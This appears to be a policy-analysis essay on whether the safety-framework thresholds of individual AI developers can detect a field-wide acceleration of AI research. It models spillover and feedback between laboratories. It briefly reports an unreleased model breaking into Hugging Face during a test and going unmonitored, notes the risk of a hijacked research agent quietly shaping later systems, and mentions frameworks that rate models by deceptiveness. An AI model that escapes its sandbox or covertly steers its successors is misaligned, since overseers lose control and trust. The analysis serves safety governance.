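# Field-wide acceleration of AI research and the limits of per-developer thresholds

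## What the thresholds are and what they count

Several companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to add safeguards when AI starts to speed up AI research. Each promise is part of a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer names the capabilities it treats as dangerous and commits to measures it will take when a model has them. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

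Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of a capability, or of its effect, at which the framework requires more safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is reached when a model can give significant help with a biological weapon to someone who has only an undergraduate science degree. Developers test their models against these thresholds. When a model comes close to one, the developer protects its parameters more tightly against theft, restricts what users can get from it, or withholds it.

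The dangers that appear most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research automation, which means using AI for work that goes into building better AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Magic listed research automation in the frameworks that METR compared. Each applies its threshold to its own models or its own progress. But a researcher at one company may use a second company's coding tool, build on a third company's published model and read papers that other people wrote with AI help. It is unclear whether thresholds set by individual developers can detect a speed-up that comes from many places at once.

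### Why developers treat research automation as a risk

A model does no direct harm by writing better training code, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists automated AI research as a threat because it could by itself make every other threat on the list develop very quickly. Safeguards take time because people have to design tests, secure computer systems and pass laws, and little of that work speeds up when AI progress does. Tom Davidson, who studies the subject at the non-profit Forethought, told Transformer for its article *When AI starts writing itself* that the period in which the worst risks emerge is the one "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". The same article cites estimates, drawn from interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make progress two to twenty times faster, a range too wide to be of much use for planning.

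Oversight may also weaken. People who no longer do the research see less of how the next model was made, and faults in one model could pass into its successor. OpenAI concedes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it cannot assume safety work will keep up and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. There is also a security risk. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that AI agents doing research inside a company have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took over one such agent could quietly influence later systems.

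A company that automates AI research first may also turn a lead of a few months into a much longer one, because better models help their developer build still better models. According to Transformer, this prospect gives companies a strong incentive to remove people from the process. A lead can't be measured from one company's models alone, because it depends on how that company compares with other developers.

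The strength of these worries depends on how much research labour limits progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the training-data company Mechanize, argued in the same article that automating research would not bring enormous gains on its own, since chips and electricity are scarce too. Davidson called limited computing power the strongest objection to a runaway process, though he thought AI might find ways to get more out of the same chips. OpenAI expects an automated researcher to work on safety problems, which would help the safeguards keep up.

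### The developers' own figures

Outsiders cannot pinpoint when the automation of AI research begins. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 commentary, predicted that it would arrive without any single recognisable event and almost entirely out of public view. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the AI companies.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the best-known figure, which is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the share of lines in production code that Anthropic's software can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code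 per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that number "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, an attempt to measure AI's role in the work instead of counting lines of code. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level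 3 or higher, and none was at level 5. Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so they depend partly on what its staff wrote down.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company bases the claim on its own measurements, which showed its research organisation using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an AI agent's running time each) for every workday of human labour in mid-August. The agents still needed help, and over six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

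These figures don't show which company has automated more, because one reports a share of code and a share of work, while the other reports a type of task and an amount of running time. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research the companies have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI produced. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". The figures are still good evidence that automation is well under way at two leading developers and rising fast. They don't measure how much faster the developers' models improve as a result, and OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress will probably lag behind its own numbers.

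### Model, company and field

A threshold can apply to what one model can do, how fast one company progresses, or how fast the whole frontier progresses.

One test of a model, which Anthropic runs before each release, gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions against reading these multiples as gains in real training. They measure a model's skill, and a company with a very skilled model may still advance slowly if it lacks chips or good ideas.

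Company-level measurements compare the models a company builds over time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt at such a measurement. These measurements count everything that contributes to the company's models, including staff, computing power and whatever it picks up from elsewhere.

The natural measure for the field is the best score any developer has reached by each date. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes this possible to track by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. The developer with the best score may change from month to month.

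Whether a developer has met a threshold can depend on the unit being assessed. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for research automation, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated one day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that both can be true, because one statement is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

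### Speed-up, uplift and attribution

A developer's pace is how much its models' capabilities improve per year. Its total speed-up is that pace divided by what the pace would be if no AI assisted research anywhere. Its own-model contribution is that pace divided by what the pace would be if the developer stopped using its own models and nothing else changed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models gain 18 points a year on some index. They would gain 15 if the company didn't use its own models, and 10 if there were no AI assistance anywhere. The total speed-up is 18/10, or 1.8, and the company's own models contribute a factor of 18/15, or 1.2. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from spillover, which is progress at one developer due to ideas, tools or models produced by another. Spillover can come through a purchased coding assistant, a published method or an open-weight model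 (one whose parameters anyone can download and run).

Labour uplift is a different quantity. It measures how many times more research work people get done with AI help. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains. Even an accurate uplift of 4 would not make progress four times as fast. If people's work takes up four-fifths of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other fifth, an uplift of 4 cuts the total to 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 of its former length. The project then goes 2.5 times as fast, and no uplift could push that past 5. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In practice, the gap between uplift and the speed of progress seems to be wide. The Indian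 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in the METR assessment, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would otherwise be, while the company's benchmark scores had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate.

That 1.9 measures change relative to the past, whereas the total speed-up is relative to what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. If progress would have slowed without AI because the easy ideas had run out, AI could be doubling a company's pace while its scores keep rising at the same rate as before. Anthropic considered this case when it revised its policy in July 2026, and decided that it would not count as crossing the threshold.

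This leaves attribution, which means working out how much of an observed speed-up came from AI assistance rather than computing power, staff or new methods, and whose AI it came from. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of coding agents, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal. Separating the effects of one company's AI from another's is harder still, and confidentiality adds to the difficulty. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently takes this spillover seriously, but the redactions also keep outsiders from checking the attribution.

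### One developer at a time

A threshold applied to each developer separately doesn't measure the acceleration of the whole field, just as a discharge permit for one factory doesn't limit the total pollution in a river. If enough factories discharge into the river, the water can be unsafe for the town downstream even when every factory complies with its permit.

Critics of per-developer thresholds argue that if every company asks only whether its own models have transformed its own research, many moderate contributions can add up to a large acceleration that no company has to report. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, writing that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on the actions of many developers.

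Defenders of per-developer thresholds can reply that a company's measure of its own pace already includes the effect of outside advances, because scores go up whether the decisive idea came from the company's own model, a rival's tool or a paper. A faster frontier must also show up as fast progress at one developer at least. Whichever developer holds the record at the end of a year started that year at or below the record, so it gained at least as much as the record did. A threshold that compares this developer with its own past could still miss the acceleration if the developer had been catching up quickly all along. Defenders can also argue that a company can put safeguards only on its own models, so it makes sense to attach the duty to something the company controls.

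Much of the disagreement is about what a given threshold counts. Anthropic's can be met in two ways. The first is that "our models" could replace the company's whole research staff, a test that outside help does not affect. The second is a dramatic acceleration in "the pace of AI progress" that plausibly owes much to automation. Spillover can count toward this second test, provided the company includes automation at other companies. Even then, the duty to respond falls on the developer that took the measurement. The rivals and tool makers whose systems contributed to the acceleration may each be well below their own thresholds, or have none.

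## How the field can speed up while no developer reaches its threshold

Whether a developer would detect a field-wide acceleration depends on what its threshold measures and how many of the developer's ideas come from outside. A small model, using only invented numbers, illustrates how these two factors interact.

### A model with two inputs

A developer's models improve because it trains them with more computing power and because it finds better methods. Suppose that growth in computing power accounts for 40% of the progress and research for the other 60%. Some of the useful research is the developer's own, and the rest is spillover. If s is the share of ideas that comes from outside, then

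pace = 0.4 + 0.6 × [(1 − s) × own research + s × others' research]

Research here means the rate at which an organisation produces useful ideas. Before AI assistance, it equals 1 for every organisation, so the pace is also 1. Computing power grows at the same rate throughout.

If AI triples research at every developer, the bracket equals 3 whatever the value of s, and each developer's pace rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. The total speed-up is also 2.2, so the field more than doubles its pace.

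To find how much a developer's own models contribute, suppose it stops using them while every other developer continues to use theirs. If half its ideas come from outside, its pace falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 1.6. Its own models therefore multiply its pace by 2.2/1.6, or 1.375. A developer that had promised new safeguards once its own models doubled its pace would not yet have to introduce them. Neither would any rival that had made the same promise, because this example assumes all developers are alike.

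| Source of ideas and tools | Pace with AI everywhere | Pace without the developer's own models | Own-model contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside ideas (s = 0) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| A tenth of ideas from outside (s = 0.1) | 2.2 | 1.12 | 1.96 |
| A quarter from outside (s = 0.25) | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.69 |
| Half from outside (s = 0.5) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.375 |
| Developer buys all its AI assistance | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

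The own-model contribution drops below 2 when s exceeds about 8%. That threshold is low partly because the total speed-up of 2.2 is only just above 2, and stronger automation would raise it. But as AI speeds up research further, the contribution approaches 1/s and never exceeds it. A developer that gets half its ideas from outside would therefore stay below 2 even if AI made research a thousand times faster everywhere.

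A threshold on total speed-up doesn't have this problem, because the pace is 2.2 in every row of the table. The eventual leader advances at least as fast as the frontier, so a threshold of 2 on its total speed-up can't miss a doubling of the frontier's pace. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposed a threshold of roughly this kind for software progress, which excludes the contribution of extra chips. A laboratory would cross that threshold if AI made the computing power it needs for a given result halve every four months instead of every twelve. Three years' worth of progress in 18 months, plausibly due to AI, would be an early warning. In practice, a developer can only compare its pace with its own past.

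Even a perfect measurement of the leader's speed wouldn't show how many developers are close behind. The figure would be 2.2 whether the leader had one near rival or ten, but each additional developer at that level is another place where safeguards can fail. The field is currently crowded. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the leading models "nearly indistinguishable". Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A developer with no threshold for research automation can also reach 2.2 without having to add any safeguards.

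### How many ideas come from outside

Nobody has measured s for a leading AI company. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how ideas leave a company that publishes little, as researchers talk to one another and change employers, and rivals reconstruct methods from public hints. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Companies also train their models on the output of rivals' models. Evidence on how much this helps is patchy, but Epoch AI thinks it could cut the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold.

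AI knowledge seems to spread unusually well through hiring. *AI Spillover is Different (2025)*, a study of firms in general, found that productivity spillovers from AI workers' moves were two to three times as large as those from other information technology. It is uncertain how far this applies to a few secretive laboratories that compete for the same specialists.

Secrecy lowers s, and Stanford HAI reports that the leading laboratories are disclosing less. Duplicated work also lowers it, because a company gains nothing from a rival's idea if it has already found that idea itself. Copying also takes work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less computing power than the American leaders, still use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs. According to Epoch AI, spillovers have not been enough to let them avoid those experiments.

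The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The study related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Among the smallest models that could reach a fixed, modest score, shared progress and company-specific techniques contributed about equally to the savings in compute.

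Taken at face value, that split would put s at roughly one half for small, efficient models. It may understate shared progress, because Mertens and colleagues count the use of another model as a teacher among a company's own techniques, even though the teacher may belong to a rival. It may also overstate shared progress, because some of what looks shared may be the same idea discovered separately at several companies.

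The leading company probably gets a smaller share of its algorithmic progress from others than its rivals do. Hjalmar Wijk, who works on risk assessment at METR, considered a company that is responsible for only 30% of its own algorithmic progress and is alone in automating its research. If automation multiplied its researchers' output by 15, only that 30% would speed up, and the company's algorithmic progress would be 5.2 times as fast (0.3 × 15 + 0.7). Wijk guessed that in practice the leader either produces most of its own progress or has rivals close enough behind to automate at about the same time.

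Those two possibilities have opposite consequences for a threshold on own-model contribution. Suppose a leader takes only a fifth of its ideas from outside, and AI makes its research 5 times as fast but everyone else's only twice as fast. Its pace is about 3.0, and without its own models it would be about 1.1. Its own models therefore contribute a factor of 2.7, so the threshold works and the criticism fails. If several rivals automate together and borrow from one another, the result is closer to the middle rows of the table. The criticism is therefore strongest when the leading companies are close together.

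### Computing power, experiments and new entrants

The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 matter as much as s. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that can be used to calculate rough weights. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. One estimate is that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Another is that they improve by a factor of 10 a year for the whole process. Gains from compute and methods multiply, so each one's share of progress is proportional to the logarithm of its growth factor. With the estimate of 10, research accounts for about 60% of progress, as in the model. With the estimate of 3, it accounts for a little over 40%, and tripling research would raise the pace only to about 1.8.

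Mertens and colleagues give research a much smaller weight at the frontier, where they attribute 80–90% of performance to computing power. If the research weight were only 0.1 or 0.2, tripling the speed of research would raise the field's pace to only 1.2 or 1.4 times what it was. Research would have to become 6 to 11 times as fast for the field's pace to double. In that case neither kind of threshold would be reached, but the field's pace would not have doubled either. On a second benchmark, of mathematics problems, computing power still accounted for about three-quarters of frontier performance. But their data end in March 2025, before AI did much research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that progress in methods must become 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, and the weights in the model give 2.7.

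Tripling research output takes more than a threefold labour uplift, because experiments also need chips. Cotra makes the simple assumption that labour and experimental compute matter about equally. Under that assumption, a threefold labour uplift multiplies research output by the square root of 3, or about 1.7, and the model's pace by only 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An attempt to measure how well extra labour can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

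New entrants have the opposite effect because they add to the stock of ideas. Suppose that new laboratories double the amount of outside research and AI then triples everyone's output, bringing others' research to 6 and a developer's own to 3. If half its ideas come from outside, the developer's pace is 3.1. Without its own models it would be 2.5, so those models multiply its pace by only 1.24. The field is faster than before, and each developer is further from its threshold. This example probably overstates the effect, because twice as many laboratories will not have twice as many different ideas. New entry also makes it harder to tell how much of the speed-up is due to AI. The newcomers' ideas count towards it if they could start only because AI did the work of a large research staff, but some of the extra pace is ordinary growth if they would have entered anyway.

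### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

So far AI has tripled research only once. Better methods also produce better models, which may speed up research again. Cunningham and eight other economists model this feedback through algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. People and AI systems together improve efficiency. Higher efficiency, combined with training compute, makes models more capable, and these models help find the next improvements.

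The economists measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if efficiency grows faster the higher it already is, even when the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. Whether that happens depends on three factors:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

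The return to research compares how fast methods improve with how fast the effort behind them grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year. For the last factor they use 6.5, the number of points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index when efficiency is multiplied by about 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms).

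The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive. That gain would improve efficiency by about 15%, which is worth about one more ECI point, so the cycle could repeat without weakening.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at roughly 9% per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which is about what sixteen successive 9% gains would produce. At that rate, each ECI point leads to only a little over half a point more, so the effect shrinks with each round. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting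 stronger.

That conclusion is fragile. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, and labour is only one part of research, so the true gain per point may be well below 9%. But if methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the required gain falls to around 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. Two of the economists, both at METR, called the calibration "very loose" in a research note that METR (2026) published in July. They wrote that the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

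An acceleration could also start and then fade. If AI improves only one part of the training process, the other parts eventually limit progress. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only become twice as fast. In a METR experiment that the paper describes, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while further spending on human researchers kept producing gains.

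### Feedback within one company and across the field

Cunningham and colleagues model a single stock of methods, with no separate companies. They say the model's output can represent either a whole economy's GDP or one company's revenue, so the loop could run inside a firm or across the field. They use field-wide growth rates for methods and chips, but their fourfold uplift comes from Anthropic's staff.

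If a company gets half of its new methods from outside, an improvement in its own research affects only the other half. Its internal feedback loop is then about half as strong, so it would need a gain of roughly 30% per ECI point to sustain an acceleration alone. The field as a whole would still need only 15%, because ideas that leave one company remain in the field.

Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this case with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress has become. Above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. For several developers, Burtsev puts the strength of every link within and between them into a matrix and calculates a single reproduction number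 for the network.

In another example with invented numbers, an improvement at either of two identical laboratories leads to a further improvement of 0.7 at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. On its own, each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.7, so its gains would fade. Together they turn one unit of improvement into 1.1 units in the next cycle and 1.21 in the one after. Burtsev proves the general result that a network can amplify improvements even when no member could do so alone.

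Burtsev also simulates three research environments from the same starting point. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader has a reproduction number of exactly 1. In the second, an open group of developers shares ideas freely, and each developer's number is below 1. The open group takes about 2.8 years to get from what Burtsev labels general intelligence to what he labels superintelligence, while the closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though he gives the open group 20% less research effort. In the third, rival blocs spend more but share less, and the same step takes about 4.4 years. Burtsev chose all the parameters for illustration, so the years are not forecasts. The simulations do show that sharing can matter more than effort if the links between developers are strong enough, but nobody has measured the strength of those links.

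Burtsev's model also distinguishes speed from amplification. A company can advance quickly by buying many more chips, even with a reproduction number well below 1. When a network's reproduction number has just passed 1, its progress may at first look ordinary, because small gains take several development cycles to build up. A developer with a threshold on total speed-up would respond once the pace had risen far enough, possibly some time after the feedback began. Detecting the change earlier would require measuring how much an improvement at one company raises research productivity at the others, which no company can work out from its own records.

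## The thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

Developers' published thresholds are much simpler than that. What each can detect depends on whose progress it counts, whose AI must have caused that progress, which earlier period is the baseline, and who decides whether the developer has reached it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second, dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise it after one of its unreleased models, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Most of that framework dates from December 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting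 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version yet, but in November it described some new practices in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), including a safety review before staff start using a model and another before its public release.

OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The newer framework treats self-improvement as one way of losing control of a model. It sorts models into tiers by how skilled, independent and deceptive they are, and none of the tiers refers to the pace of research.

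OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This threshold measures labour uplift and counts only the uplift from OpenAI's own model. At this level OpenAI must meet stricter security standards. High also requires safeguards against misuse before release for biological and cyber capabilities, but not for self-improvement.

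It is hard to tell when a model has become as useful as a good engineer. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A mid-career engineer would presumably do much better. But when the company asked researchers how much of their team's headcount they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40%.

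OpenAI defines its Critical threshold as fully automated AI research and development, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which could exist before research had sped up. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", at a pace OpenAI can sustain for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement the size of the step from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. An early analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet specified any such safeguards.

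The lagging indicator measures OpenAI's progress, but it requires the model to be capable of "causing" the improvement, which can be read loosely or strictly. If OpenAI's model only has to play a part, a fivefold pace would count even if many of the ideas came from elsewhere. If the model has to account for the whole factor of 5, the indicator could miss a very large field-wide acceleration. In the numerical model from the previous section, suppose each developer gets half its ideas from outside and AI makes research about 7.7 times as fast everywhere. OpenAI's pace rises to 5, but it would still be 3 if the company stopped using its own models, so those models contribute a factor of 5/3, or about 1.7. That factor can never exceed 1/s, where s is the share of ideas from outside, so a developer could reach 5 on the strict reading only if it got less than a fifth of its ideas from outside.

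If OpenAI dropped the word "causing", it could reach the threshold just by buying many more chips. The leading indicator avoids attribution, since it depends only on what a model can do. However, if a rival built a superhuman research agent, OpenAI would not be at Critical until it had one too.

OpenAI makes these judgements itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

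### Google DeepMind's acceleration and automation levels

Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026, and it was still the newest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The framework sets two thresholds for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the automation level if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

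Google DeepMind's acceleration level comes closer to covering the whole field than anything in OpenAI's framework. The model has to be Google's, but the definition does not restrict who uses it or whose progress speeds up. If researchers at other companies used Gemini, Google's main model family, to speed up their work, that could count toward the level.

In practice, Google may look for evidence mainly in its own laboratories. It explains in the framework that it may use information about how far it has accelerated its own research, because it doesn't expect other groups to "put significantly more effort into ML R&D" than it does. That assumption is reasonable for any single rival, but the combined effort of all the other developers could easily be larger than Google's.

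Google's phrase "historical rates" doesn't specify a baseline year or a multiple. If the baseline moves forward, a gradual acceleration could go unnoticed. Suppose progress became 30% faster every year and Google always compared it with the year before. Every comparison would show a factor of 1.3, but after four years the pace would have nearly tripled. OpenAI avoids this problem by using 2024 as a fixed baseline.

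Google's response to reaching a threshold is also milder. It can continue development, but must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to get advance notice. It may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggests that the safety margin has become too small. The framework doesn't limit this to Google's own progress, so faster progress across the field could prompt earlier testing.

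Google decides whether a model has reached a threshold, with help from outside experts "as needed", and concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the update an improvement but found the new governance section thin and external accountability limited.

### Other developers

METR's comparison describes the frameworks of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI as they stood in December 2025, and the companies may have changed them since. Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks cover research automation. Meta's thresholds cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's framework covers malicious use and loss of control.

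| Threshold | Whose progress counts | Whose AI must cause it | Baseline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Work done by OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's model | 2024 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | None, tests a model's ability | OpenAI's model | Human research scientists | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | OpenAI's | OpenAI's model | 2024 | OpenAI |
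| Google DeepMind, acceleration | "AI progress", which Google may judge from its own | Google's model | "Historical rates" | Google |
| Google DeepMind, automation | None, tests a model's ability | Google's model | A Google research team at similar cost | Google |
| Amazon, automated AI research | None, tests a model's ability | Amazon's model | No past pace | Amazon |
| Microsoft, advanced autonomy | None, tests a model's ability | Microsoft's model | No past pace | Microsoft |
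| Meta | No threshold for research automation | – | – | – |
| xAI | No threshold for research automation | – | – | – |

Microsoft treats AI research as part of a wider category, advanced autonomy, and uses qualitative descriptions to rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. Amazon's development team applies safeguards when tests show that an Amazon model has crossed a threshold. Neither company's test measures the pace of AI research, so neither would reveal that the field had sped up. But a model can cross either company's threshold even if it was built on rivals' ideas.

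Many developers have no published threshold. METR's list of twelve companies with safety frameworks does not include Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, or any Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI or MiniMax.

### Clauses about other developers

Some frameworks let a company take its rivals' safeguards into account when it sets its own. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision, which included this clause, divided AI safety experts.

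Google applies similar reasoning to misuse. For example, when it decides whether a model with dangerous cyber capabilities is safe to release, it may consider whether "other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations". It doesn't list this consideration for research automation, where it compares models only on security. It may judge its security adequate if its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities or risks. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a capability already available elsewhere might not count.

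This reasoning makes some sense for weapons. If anyone can already get dangerous advice from a model without safeguards, a second source of the same advice may add little risk. The reasoning works less well for research automation, because a second company that automates its research can speed up the field further. The clauses also can justify weaker safeguards when rivals are careless, but don't require stronger ones when rivals speed up.

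### The criticism of OpenAI's Critical level

The most detailed published criticism of OpenAI's threshold is an online post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. It mainly argues that the lagging indicator would come too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make two and a half years of progress at its 2024 pace before it had to halt; the post's figure is around three years. The post contrasts OpenAI's factor of 5 with Anthropic's factor of 2. It also argues that the leading indicator would come too late to be useful, because a model would already have to be better than people at AI research.

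The post's figure of three years is the delay before OpenAI must halt, but the company promises to act sooner. It says it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and add protections during development if it forecasts that a model will reach Critical. The High level is meant to come well before Critical, so that OpenAI has time to invest in safety research and security. These steps answer part of the objection, though they leave much more to the company's discretion than an obligation to stop would.

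Another complaint is that nobody could tell whether OpenAI had reached the level. The framework doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or specify the number of months. Even the best-studied trend is uncertain. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of pretraining doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months. That uncertainty is also a reason to choose a high multiple, because with a threefold range in the estimate, an apparent doubling of the pace could easily be a measurement error, while a fivefold increase that lasted for months would be harder to dismiss. An earlier threshold would give more false alarms, and if the response is to halt development, each false alarm would halt it unnecessarily.

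The post also objects that OpenAI assesses itself. Outside organisations tested the biological and cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but none assessed self-improvement. The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports this objection. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

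OpenAI has applied a Critical threshold to itself in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, when it had only preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might be at Critical, it tightened its monitoring of the model and paused many of the tasks that used it. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was at Critical. This is good evidence that OpenAI will act before it is certain. It is weaker evidence of how the company would act on self-improvement, because it is easier to test whether a model can break into a computer system than whether it has made research go five times as fast. OpenAI accepts that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and supports a legal requirement for independent assessment.

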